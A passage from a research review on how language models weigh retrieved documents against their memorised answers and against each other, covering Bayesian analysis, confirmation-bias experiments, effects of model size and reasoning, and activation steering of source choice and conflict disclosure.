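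The closest test on newer models uses the model's own earlier reply in place of the supporting passage. Jeripity Venkata put each model's prior answer in the conversation as its previous turn, then told the model that a new source disagreed and supplied the false sentence. The table compares the results with those for the false sentence alone, for the least and most popular thirds of the questions.

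| Model | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After answering, least popular | After answering, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

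The figures are the share of questions on which the model gave the false answer. Once a model had answered, popularity made a clear difference in every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models still followed the sentence more often than not, so the newer results support the link with popularity better than the claim that models usually keep their prior answer.

DeepSeek V3's low figures also include many replies (25.5%) that gave neither answer. The prompt changed in two ways, adding both the earlier reply and an announcement that a new source disagreed. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its discussion section mistakenly reports GPT-5.5's figure for the least popular questions as its figure for the most popular, so the result needs to be replicated.

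*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. If that holds, models resist documents most where their stored answer is most likely to be out of date. On PopQA, Jeripity Venkata found no effect of how often editors had revised a subject's Wikidata entry, but that dataset consists mostly of stable facts, such as who directed a film.

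### What Bayes' rule predicts

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that document D₁ supports A while D₂ supports B. If the documents' errors are independent, Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(A | D₁, D₂) / P(B | D₁, D₂) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D₁ | A) / P(D₁ | B)] × [P(D₂ | A) / P(D₂ | B)]

The first bracket is the odds of A against B before reading any document. Each of the others is a likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the document would be if A were true than if B were true. A document from a source that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, if it supports A, and 1/4 if it supports B.

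If a model gives A a prior probability of 0.7, the prior odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The table shows the calculation for each possible prompt when sources are right 80% of the time.

| Documents | Odds of A | Probability of A | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 0.70 | A |
| Only D₂, opposing | 2.33 × 1/4 = 0.58 | 0.37 | B |
| Only D₁, supporting | 2.33 × 4 = 9.33 | 0.90 | A |
| Both | 2.33 × 4 × 1/4 = 2.33 | 0.70 | A |

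The two results are consistent because the same unbiased calculation produces both. One opposing document is enough to change the model's answer, and adding an equally strong supporting document cancels its effect and restores A, the model's prior answer. Because a forced choice shows only the more probable answer, the model picks A every time when both documents are present.

On questions like this one, an unbiased model would therefore have a memorization ratio of 100%. The ratios on PopQA are well below that, at 43–65%, so they are not evidence that models rely too much on their priors. Real pairs of passages differ in strength, which explains part of the gap. An opposing passage outweighs a prior of 0.7 if it is more than 2.33 times as strong as the supporting passage, but it has to be more than 19 times as strong to outweigh a prior of 0.95. If models are surer of facts about popular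 subjects, their memorization ratio will rise with popularity even if they are unbiased.

The two patterns in *ClashEval* also fit the formula. A confident model has a high P(A), and an implausible value in a document has a low P(B). Both raise the prior odds against the document.

On PopQA, the memorization ratio rose in seven of the eight models when each side had two passages instead of one. This comes closer to a test of whether models overweight passages that agree with what they already believe, because without overweighting the odds should stay the same if all the passages are equally strong. But the ratio would also rise if the passages added on the supporting side were stronger than those added on the other side.

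The likelihood ratio of a document depends on how often documents like it are right, and a model usually cannot tell this from the prompt. A model with a prior of 0.7 should nearly always defer to a source that is right 95% of the time, but keep its own answer against one that is right 60% of the time. Pham and Tran's argument centres on this problem, though they use "prior" to mean the share of reliable contexts in a given system, not the model's confidence in an answer. They prove that any rule fixed without knowing that share scores worse than the best possible rule for at least some shares, unless it is optimal for all of them. Nearly always accepting a claim from a single sentence is therefore a reasonable default in a system with reliable documents and a dangerous one elsewhere. Some methods for handling conflicts supply this share directly.

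Psychologists also find it hard to tell bias from justified confidence in people. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) shows that someone who is very sure of a view will change it slowly under correct Bayesian updating, and that two people with different priors can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Stubbornness alone therefore does not prove bias in people or in models.

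### An experiment that separates prior from bias

A biased model weights a document according to whether it agrees with the prior. In logarithms, with w₊ and w₋ as the weights on the agreeing and opposing documents, the two-document case becomes

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w₊ · log 4 − w₋ · log 4

An unbiased model has both weights equal to 1. If w₋ is 0.5, opposing evidence shifts the log-odds half as much, and the probability of A after both documents is 0.82 instead of 0.70. The model chooses A in either case, so counting its answers after both documents does not reveal the bias. Showing it only the opposing document does, because the biased model would still give A a probability of 0.54 and choose it, while an unbiased model would switch to the other answer.

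To test whether a model discounts documents that contradict its prior, an experimenter has to show it the same document once when the document agrees with the prior and once when it contradicts it. For example, the experimenter could invent a television series and give the model background information that makes an April premiere more likely in half of the runs and a May premiere more likely in the other half. Every run would include the same page supporting April. If that page raises the log-odds of April by 1.39 (log 4) when the model already leans towards April, but by only 0.69 (log 2) when it leans towards May, the model is giving the page less weight because it contradicts the prior. Repeating the test with a page supporting May, and showing each pair of pages in both orders, would control for any general preference for one date or position.

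The comparison has to use log-odds because equally strong documents can change a probability by different amounts. In the table of unbiased results, the supporting document alone raised the probability of A by 0.20, while the equally strong opposing document alone lowered it by 0.33. Asking the model to rate each document's credibility would not work as a test for bias either, because when a reader does not know how reliable a source is, a report that contradicts a confident belief is legitimate evidence that the source is poor.

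*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a weakness in setting the prior through the prompt. Models were given evidence about a coin, either as a list of tosses or as a count of heads and tails. For a model that starts with no preference about the coin, the correct probability of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and one more head raises it to 0.6. The correct probability is also 0.5 after 20 heads in 40 tosses, but one more head raises it only to 0.51.

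In five of the six models that could be tested this way, beliefs formed from a list of tosses and beliefs formed from a summary shifted by clearly different amounts after the same new tosses, even when the models' estimates beforehand matched. A prior of 0.7 set by a prompt may therefore behave differently from a prior of 0.7 learned in training. Experiments should test both, using real topics on which different models start with opposite answers.

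No one seems to have run this experiment with conflicting documents. The closest is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, who used advice in place of documents. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded its confidence, c. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy a, had chosen the same answer or the other one. The other model did not exist, so the researchers controlled both its answer and its accuracy. When the advice opposes the model's choice, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the choice was right as

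c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

With c = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, so the model should keep its answer but with less confidence.

In half of the runs, the researchers hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer from it. In those runs, the model changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required after opposing advice and 1.095 times as much after agreeing advice, which is the reverse of confirmation bias. The ratio could be unstable when the correct change is close to zero, as it is for advice barely better than chance, but the points at which the model switched answers show the same pattern.

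| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Confidence above which the model should keep its answer | Confidence above which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice contains no information, yet it usually changed the model's answer when the model's confidence was 77% or lower.

Opposing advice changed the model's answer in 39.2% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 85.0% when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 0.21 even when the advice gave no answer, so the model was treating its own reply as new evidence. On an easy task, the model changed its visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not simply copying what it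 saw. GPT-4o showed the same combination of reluctance to change a visible answer and overreaction to opposing advice.

The model saw its own words in both experiments, as the supporting passage in the two-passage test and as the earlier reply in Jeripity Venkata's version, and this may partly explain its resistance. Using third-party passages on both sides would rule this out. The advice experiment also differs from a RAG system, because real documents seldom come with a stated accuracy and their content can be more persuasive than a bare "a" or "b".

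Other studies report the usual form of confirmation bias, in which models respond more to supporting evidence than to conflicting evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that supporting evidence raised confidence in every model it tested. When the evidence conflicted, only GPT-4o, asked to state its confidence in words or numbers, became both less confident and less accurate, as the study's Bayesian assumption requires. This is weak evidence that models ignore conflicting evidence, because a document can persuade a model completely without lowering its confidence if the model switches to the document's answer and reports high confidence in that answer.

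*DERELAB* (2026) reports confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Its tasks involve defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until an exception appears. For example, one can conclude that a bird flies until one learns that it is a penguin. On these tasks, models often fail to revise a conclusion as they should, which could reflect difficulty with exceptions as well as extra weight on agreeing evidence. Neither *DERELAB* nor *From Evidence to Belief* gives the model two equally strong documents and switches which one agrees with its prior belief.

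*Martingale Score* (2025) takes an approach that does not require anyone to know how strong the evidence is. Under Bayes' rule, the average of a person's later beliefs, weighted by how likely they are, equals the present belief:

E[P(A | evidence)] = P(A)

If a model's 70% beliefs regularly rise to 80% after more reasoning, it should have believed 80% from the start. The score measures how far a model departs from this rule. The study found that beliefs became entrenched in many set-ups, more so on opinion questions than on forecasts. In forecasting, higher scores were associated with less accurate probabilities. The rule holds only when evidence arrives as often as the model should expect it to, so it does not directly apply to tests in which researchers give every question one document on each side.

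### Failing to look for contrary evidence

Psychologists also use "confirmation bias" to mean a tendency to look for evidence that fits a belief. The experiments with documents cannot measure this tendency because the model does not choose what it reads. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested for it with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes another three to learn whether they also obey it.

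In Wason's version, the numbers were 2, 4, 6 and the rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "increasing even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guess, also gets a yes and shows that the guess is wrong. The researchers measured the ratio of tests that broke the model's current guess to tests that fitted it. Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning had a ratio of 0.15 and found the rule in 21% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ratio of 0.66 and found the rule in 73%. Prompts that encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% across the six models that reasoned step by step. Across the five models that did not reason step by step, the average stayed at about 19%.

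A low ratio is not always a mistake, because a test that fits the guess can disprove it if the hidden rule is narrower. For example, someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" can test 1, 2, 3 and learn that it breaks the rule. The ratio also doesn't fully explain success. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B's ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, but it found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%.

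The two failures can combine when a model writes its own search queries. A model that expects the May date for Prison Break and searches for "Prison Break season 5 May 30" may retrieve only pages that mention that date. It could then weigh every retrieved page correctly and still give the wrong date, because the search did not return the page with the April date.

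## Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Most experiments with repeated, reordered or relabelled documents used open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and many asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. The tendencies they found might fade in larger models, or in models that reason before they answer. Larger models seem to read documents more accurately, but the repetition and order of documents still affect their answers. The effect of reasoning is much less certain because few studies have tested it on documents that contradict each other.

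### GroupQA's evidence on size

Naphade reports that larger models resist documents more. The evidence is plasticity, the average absolute change in a model's probability of "Yes" when it receives documents. The study measured this for ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 GroupQA questions, and fitted a curve:

plasticity ≈ 0.180 · x^(−0.097)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives a plasticity of 0.180 at 1 billion parameters, 0.147 at 8 billion and 0.119 at 70 billion. A 70-fold increase in size lowers plasticity by about a third, and halving plasticity would take roughly 1,300 times as many parameters. Naphade concludes that the priors of larger models require "exponentially stronger evidence" to displace, but the curve is too flat to support that.

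The slope is also uncertain. Size accounts for slightly less than half of the variation between the ten models (R² = 0.472). If Naphade fitted a straight line to the logarithms and the models are independent, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from about −0.18 to −0.01. Plasticity could then fall by 5% to 54% between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Naphade also notes that the Llama and Qwen families have different baselines, so an uneven mix of families across sizes could affect the slope.

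Elsewhere in the study, the difference between models looks far larger. Naphade gives a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and describes the smaller model as about ten times more volatile. But the fitted curve predicts 0.119 for a 70-billion-parameter model, 16 times the stated value for Llama. The table compares the stated values with the averages and flip rates Naphade reports for the four main models.

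| Model | Average P(Yes), no documents | Average P(Yes), all documents | Difference | Stated plasticity | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.551 | 0.629 | 0.078 | 0.075 | 17.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.001 | not stated | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.007 | 0.0074 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.671 | 0.064 | not stated | 10.4% |

Both stated plasticities are close to the difference between the two averages, which is not the same as plasticity because opposite changes cancel out. The difference can be misleading, as with Gemini-2.5-FL, which has the smallest difference of the four models but the highest flip rate.

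The flip rate of Llama-3.1-70B also makes 0.0074 implausible as an average absolute change. If the documents had affected only the 12.1% of answers that flipped, the probabilities of those answers would have moved by about 0.06 on average, so nearly all of them would have had to start very close to 0.5. This is not proof, because flips are measured from generated answers and plasticity from probabilities, but 0.0074 is most likely the net change in the average, with increases and decreases cancelling out.

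Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer about 0.7 times as often as DeepSeek-R1-8B. When every document opposed the prior answer, the two models changed their answers at similar rates, 62.9% and 67.6%. Llama-3.1-70B therefore probably changes its answer too often for rigidity to explain why it named the decisive document so rarely or why document order affected it so little. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of size and training, because DeepSeek-R1-8B was trained to write out its reasoning and Llama-3.1-70B was not.

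Even if plasticity does fall as models get larger, that would not show that larger models give documents less weight, because the same evidence moves a more decisive prior less. A document that doubles the odds of "Yes" raises a prior of 0.60 by 0.15 but a prior of 0.95 by only 0.024. Naphade reports lower entropy, meaning more decisive priors, for Llama-3.1-70B (0.758) than for DeepSeek-R1-8B (0.852), which suggests that this effect matters here. Comparing changes in log-odds would remove the problem.

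### Larger models have more to remember

One would expect models that know more to have more decisive priors. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters recall facts, and found that recall improves steadily with the logarithm of size (R² of 0.794). Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen did worse.

*Memory vs. Context?* measures how often 31 models answer from memory when the prompt contains a false fact. The rank correlation between model size and answering from memory was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model did so more often than every smaller one. Part of this correlation arises because small models don't know the facts being tested. Even without a false statement in the prompt, the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly, so they had no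 correct memory to answer from.

The correlation was weaker on subjects that most of the models knew. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the facts about capitals and official languages, and the correlations there were 0.48 and 0.43, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 on the other four subjects. Among the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions, size hardly predicted the answers about capitals (a correlation of 0.14).

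Small changes in the prompt's wording had much larger effects than model size. The usual prompt falsely states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks "What is the capital of Poland?" With this prompt, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0% of the time and Qwen3-32B 2.1%. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the figures rose to 95.0% and 95.2%. A study that used only one of these prompts would have concluded that the same models almost never give the remembered answer, or that they almost always do.

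Larger Pythia models were better at using the meaning of a statement. The researchers changed the false sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London." A model that only copies a nearby city name would still answer London. The negation made little difference to the 160-million-parameter model, but it lowered the share of such answers by 42 percentage points in the 12-billion-parameter model. The effect weakened when other text separated the sentence from the question. Repeating a statement, however, influenced Pythia models of every size. A larger model can therefore be better at understanding a sentence and still give far too much weight to a second copy of it.

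*MillStone* summarises an older result that seems to contradict GroupQA. In tests with ConflictBank, larger models were more susceptible to knowledge conflicts than smaller ones in the same family, and they favoured later pieces of evidence. If susceptibility means lost accuracy, larger models may have lost more because they had more right answers to begin with. Their preference for later evidence is harder to reconcile with newer tests, in which models favoured earlier evidence, and is another reason not to expect size to determine the direction of an order effect.

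### Size when documents disagree with each other

ContextConflict is a better test of size for conflicts between documents, because it includes a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. Yang and colleagues found that the larger Llama model was much more accurate on questions with a right answer. Accuracy rose from 27.5% in Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0% in Llama-3.1-70B on misinformation, and from 19.5% to 49.7% on conflicts over time. The gains between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B were smaller. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 44.1% on faulty reasoning, but by only 1.3 points on conflicts over time, and it barely changed on misinformation (51.8% for the smaller model and 51.4% for the larger).

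Training seems to matter at least as much as size, since GPT-OSS-20B beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on misinformation and conflicts over time. A larger model is also more likely to know the answer already, so higher accuracy does not show that it weighs documents better.

The summaries are more informative about balance. Yang and colleagues write that balance does not improve consistently with capability, and cite GPT-OSS-120B's score of 31.9 against 39.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. But the larger model did better in this example, because a lower score means more even use of the documents. The table gives all six comparisons.

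| Type of conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 41.5 | 27.7 | 39.8 | 31.9 |
| Granularity | 34.4 | 30.3 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Perspective | 36.9 | 32.4 | 34.5 | 31.0 |

The larger model did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception is GPT-OSS on granularity, which would have been a better example for Yang and colleagues' argument than the one they used.

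The GPT-OSS results depend on the model that calculates the scores. The researchers repeated the calculation with two other scorers, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B. With both scorers, Llama-3.1-70B beat the smaller Llama model on all three types, while GPT-OSS-120B did better than the smaller GPT-OSS model on ambiguity but worse on perspective. On granularity, the better GPT-OSS model depended on the scorer. The evidence that size improves balance is therefore good for the Llama pair and mixed for the GPT-OSS pair.

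Even the more balanced models were not fully balanced. On perspective conflicts, the seven models' scores ranged only from 29.8 for GPT-5 to 36.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues also report that the first document contributed the most in all seven, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

In tests by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 models switched to the repeated table, regardless of size (3 to 72 billion parameters). Llama-3.1-70B also had a strong position bias in these tests, although order changed its answers only slightly in GroupQA.

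Size made more difference to whether models declined to answer. With no sources named, the average probability of "Can't be answered" was 20.0% in Gemma-3-27B but 1.3% in Gemma-3-4B, and 43.9% in Llama-3.1-70B but 1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. This probability did not rise with size in every family. It peaked at 32 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, and the OLMo-2 models almost never declined at any size.

Schuster and colleagues also tested models on conflicting tables, one labelled as coming from "User" and the other from "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's value and larger ones the user's, except in the Gemma family, where every model chose the user's. Neither label is evidence about a fictional person's date of birth, so the larger models were more deferential to users without being more accurate.

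### Step-by-step prompting

GroupQA is also the main source for the finding that step-by-step reasoning makes no difference. Naphade compared the probability of "Yes" with and without prompting models to reason step by step, and the average changed by less than 0.5 percentage points at every model size. Naphade concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies an answer the model has already reached.

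That outcome was likely because the models were told to reason after giving their first response, which they could still see. In the advice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was less than half as likely to abandon its first answer when that answer was visible. Naphade's models may have kept their answers for the same reason, and the test can't show what would have happened if they had reasoned first.

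The reported change is also an average of increases and decreases, which can cancel out. Naphade's plot of individual answers before and after reasoning shows a high correlation, so the average probably doesn't hide large changes. But the study reports no repetition or order experiments with step-by-step reasoning. Its conclusion that reasoning does not correct these biases is based only on how little the answers changed, and the biases themselves could have grown or shrunk.

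*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models that had to explain their reasoning before choosing an option, though the choices were economic instead of between documents. The study estimated each model's position bias, where zero means no bias and the sign gives its direction.

| Model | Position bias, immediate answer | Position bias, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
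| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the estimated position bias larger in all four models and reversed its direction in Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices more deterministic, which may explain part of the increase. The result still counts against the idea that a small model will notice and correct a position bias if it reasons step by step.

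### Models trained to reason at length

Asking an ordinary model to explain itself is different from using a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. The evidence on models trained this way is mixed.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of the useful document in the prompt affected accuracy less in reasoning models than in other models. It recommends using more reasoning tokens as a general remedy for position bias. The paper measured accuracy at each position, which tests whether a model can find an answer, not whether it can choose between two. Reasoning could plausibly help much more with finding an answer, because the model can reread the documents and copy out the relevant passage. When two passages give different dates, rereading finds both but gives the model no reason to prefer either.

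*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on a set of cognitive biases, pairing reasoning models with similar models that do not reason. Each reasoning model ran ten times per condition, with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. The study also recorded how many tokens the models used, since they may stop well before the limit. No reasoning model showed less bias than its counterpart, and bias did not reliably fall in any model as its reasoning got longer. The study tested general biases rather than conflicts between documents, so it is only indirect evidence that longer reasoning will not remove repetition or order effects.

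One study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), does combine reasoning with contradictory documents. It tested eight models, some prompted to reason, some trained to do so, and some with that reasoning switched off. The models reasoned, then stated their confidence, then answered, which avoids the problem in GroupQA's design. In the reference condition, the models followed the document 95.0–99.0% of the time and none held to its own answer. These rates are so close to 100% that the condition could hardly show a benefit from reasoning.

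*Memory vs. Context?* included three reasoning models from the Ministral family, which answered from memory 5.0 percentage points less often on average than the versions without further training, while the ordinary instruction-trained versions did so 20.9 points more often. But the researchers limited every model's answer to 10 tokens, too few for any reasoning, so the reasoning models' results show how training to reason changed their immediate answers, not what happens when they reason.

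### Tests on recent frontier models

Researchers have tested several recent commercial models on conflicting information, but each experiment covers only one or two of the cues. The table lists the main experiments.

| Cue tested | Models | Kind of conflict | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passage | GPT-5.2 | With memory | Sun and colleagues |
| Single false sentence | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | With memory | Jeripity Venkata |
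| Language | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini | Between documents | Östling and Kurfalı |
| Position in a summary | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Between documents | Yang and colleagues |

The strongest models still seem to have at least some of these tendencies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the claim in a single false sentence almost every time, which is evidence against the idea that models resist documents more as they improve. GPT-5.2 strongly favoured English sentences, although Östling and Kurfalı ran it at its lowest reasoning effort. The experiment that separated the effect of repetition from that of additional sources used only open-weight models.

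The ContextConflict results come closest to testing how frontier reasoning models handle documents that disagree. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, still drew most on the first document. This is good evidence that reasoning does not eliminate primacy, but it doesn't show whether reasoning affects it, because Yang and colleagues did not compare the same model with more and less reasoning. The design of *The Long Road to the Same Answer* would allow that comparison. An experimenter could give one model the same pair of contradictory pages in both orders, with and without an extra copy of one page, at each reasoning limit, and measure whether the order and repetition effects shrink as the model uses more tokens.

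## How the choice forms inside the network

With open models, researchers can record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and can change them partway through. In two small models, they have found one signal that tracks which document the answer comes from and a separate signal that tracks whether the answer will mention that the documents disagree.

### Activations and directions

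A language model processes text in a series of layers. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

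The values of the vector at a given layer are its activations. To find out whether they contain some piece of information, researchers can average the activations in two groups of cases and subtract one average from the other:

v = (μ₂ − μ₁) / |μ₂ − μ₁|

Here μ₂ might be the average activation vector over answers taken from document 2, and μ₁ the average over answers taken from document 1. The result, v, is a vector of length 1. Multiplying a new activation vector by v entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score called a linear readout. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs is called steering.

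Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the vector has only two entries, μ₂ is (2, 5) and μ₁ is (−1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). μ₂ scores 5.2 and μ₁ scores 0.2, so a new activation of (1, 3), which scores 3.0, is slightly closer to the document 2 average. Adding 2v changes the activation to (2.2, 4.6) and raises its score to 5.0, close to the document 2 average. If the model then switches to document 2's answer, the direction can influence the choice.

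### A direction for the chosen document

Assefa and Cho applied this method to conflicts between documents. They took 500 questions from FaithEval, each with two contradictory documents, and ran every question through Qwen3.5-0.8B with the documents in both orders. They computed the direction from 128 of the questions, used 32 others to choose the layer and token position, and tested the direction on the remaining 340.

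The best readout came from layer 13, averaged over the answer's tokens. Its AUROC was 0.994, meaning that a randomly chosen answer from document 2 scored higher than one from document 1 about 99.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The AUROC was 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 after the order swap, so the score depends on which document the model uses, not on which one the dataset lists as true. Assefa and Cho also report that a related signal, computed from individual neurons, depends on the chosen document's place in the prompt. It averaged between −1.3 and −0.6 for answers from the first document in the prompt, and between 4.1 and 5.0 for answers from the second. The direction therefore seems to mark where in the prompt the answer came from.

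The readout was much weaker on the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response. It is clear only around the words of the answer, so it is more useful for identifying a choice than for predicting it. For short factual answers, comparing the answer with the two documents would usually give the same information.

Steering is a stronger test because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. The researchers used 100 of the test questions with the documents in both orders, for 200 prompts in all, and added or subtracted the direction near the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. The percentages below count only answers that match a single document.

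| Change to the activations | Answers from document 2 | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | |
| Direction added | 74.7% | 41 to document 2, 1 to document 1 |
| Direction subtracted | 32.2% | 35 to document 1, 1 to document 2 |
| Random direction, same size | 51.0–52.3% | |

Assefa and Cho included the random direction because any large change to the activations might disrupt the computation and scramble the answers. They chose one at right angles to the learned direction and applied it at the same layer with the same strength. It left the share of document 2 answers almost unchanged, so the switches depend on the particular direction and not on the size of the change. Even the learned direction did not switch most answers. Adding it switched 41 of the 97 answers that had come from document 1, and subtracting it switched 35 of the 103 that had come from document 2.

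The researchers also looked for the parts of the network that produce the signal and found about 156 neurons (single units in the feed-forward parts), mostly in layers 11 to 14. The neurons' combined contribution along the direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with an average of 0.536 for random sets of neurons from the same layers. In 14 pairs of prompts, a single attention head in layer 11 restored about 65% of the neurons' signal, which is preliminary evidence that attention passes information about the source to these neurons.

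The preference seems to start before the neurons' signal. Assefa and Cho examined 30 questions with the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an intermediate layer to see which token it already favours. On the typical question, the model favoured one document's answer from about layer 4 or 5, whereas that signal began around layer 11. By layer 13, the direction probably reflects an existing preference, although steering shows that later layers can still respond to the direction.

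In Gemma 3 1B, the readout was nearly as good, with an AUROC of 0.980, but steering had much less effect. It switched the source of 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction, and 27 of the 28 moved the predicted way. It also changed the wording of 83 answers, compared with 39 for the random direction. The difference between the models may partly reflect steering strength, which was 0.05 in Gemma, applied only while it was responding, and 3 in Qwen. The Gemma result is good evidence that the direction has some influence on the choice, but not that it controls it.

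### Registering a conflict and mentioning it

Yang and colleagues tested whether models register contradictions at all. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish conflicting ContextConflict items from consistent versions of the same items. For most types of conflict, the classifiers' AUROC was above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Conflicts about time or shared names became detectable earliest in the network, and misinformation and faulty reasoning later. GPT-OSS-20B gave similar results.

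Prompt length could partly explain the high scores. The researchers made the consistent versions by removing evidence, such as the false documents, and report no comparison between prompts of similar length. Items about conflicts over time average 2.26 documents, so many of their consistent versions must contain a single document. A classifier that could only tell one document from two would do well on these items without any information about contradiction.

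One result suggests that length is not the whole explanation. Some items consist of AllSides news articles that cover the same event with different emphasis but never contradict each other outright. The classifier performed near chance on these items, even though their consistent versions also have fewer articles. It did well on debate questions from another dataset, Perspectrum, where the documents openly affirm or deny the same claim. The activations therefore seem to contain much more information about open contradictions than about disagreements that a reader has to infer.

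Assefa and Cho's matched prompts control for length more directly. The neurons' signal was stronger for two contradictory documents than for two that agreed or for one alone. The difference also appeared on 55 questions where the model's answer without documents matched neither document.

If the network registers the conflict, a one-sided answer may reflect a failure to report it. Assefa and Cho looked for a separate signal of whether the model would disclose the conflict. They asked the model to describe any disagreement, which it did in 35.3% of responses, and compared activations for those responses with activations for plain one-sided answers. The best disclosure readout was at layer 17, deeper in the network than the source-choice readout at layer 13, but earlier in the text, on the last token before the response began. It was less accurate than the source-choice readout, with an AUROC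 of 0.767, which rose to 0.855 when they compared plain answers only with responses that left the conflict unresolved. In Gemma, source choice was also clearest at an earlier layer (12) than disclosure (17).

They then tried to correct the failures, using 109 questions that Qwen could not answer without the documents and had answered one-sidedly despite the instruction. Adding the disclosure direction made the model mention the conflict in 20 cases, and adding it more strongly did so in 29. Combining it with a second direction at layer 23, meant to keep the response from settling on one side, raised the number to 46. In the Pokémon example, the response had originally given only 1989, but now reported both dates and said that the documents could not settle the matter.

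Of the 46 responses, 27 took no side. Another 56 of the 109 answers were still one-sided with both directions. The 46 came from the best of several settings tested on the same failures, so the method would probably recover a smaller share of new failures. The number of disclosures could not have fallen, because it started at zero by design.

Choosing a document and disclosing the conflict seem to be partly separate processes, since they involve different layers and positions. Steering the model's choice of document and measuring whether disclosure changes, then doing the reverse, would test this more directly.

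### Documents against memory

Most earlier work on the network's internals studied conflicts between the prompt and what the model had memorised. Some of it focused on attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that some heads promote the answer in the prompt and others promote the memorised one. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin and colleagues intervened on attention to shift models between the two sources.

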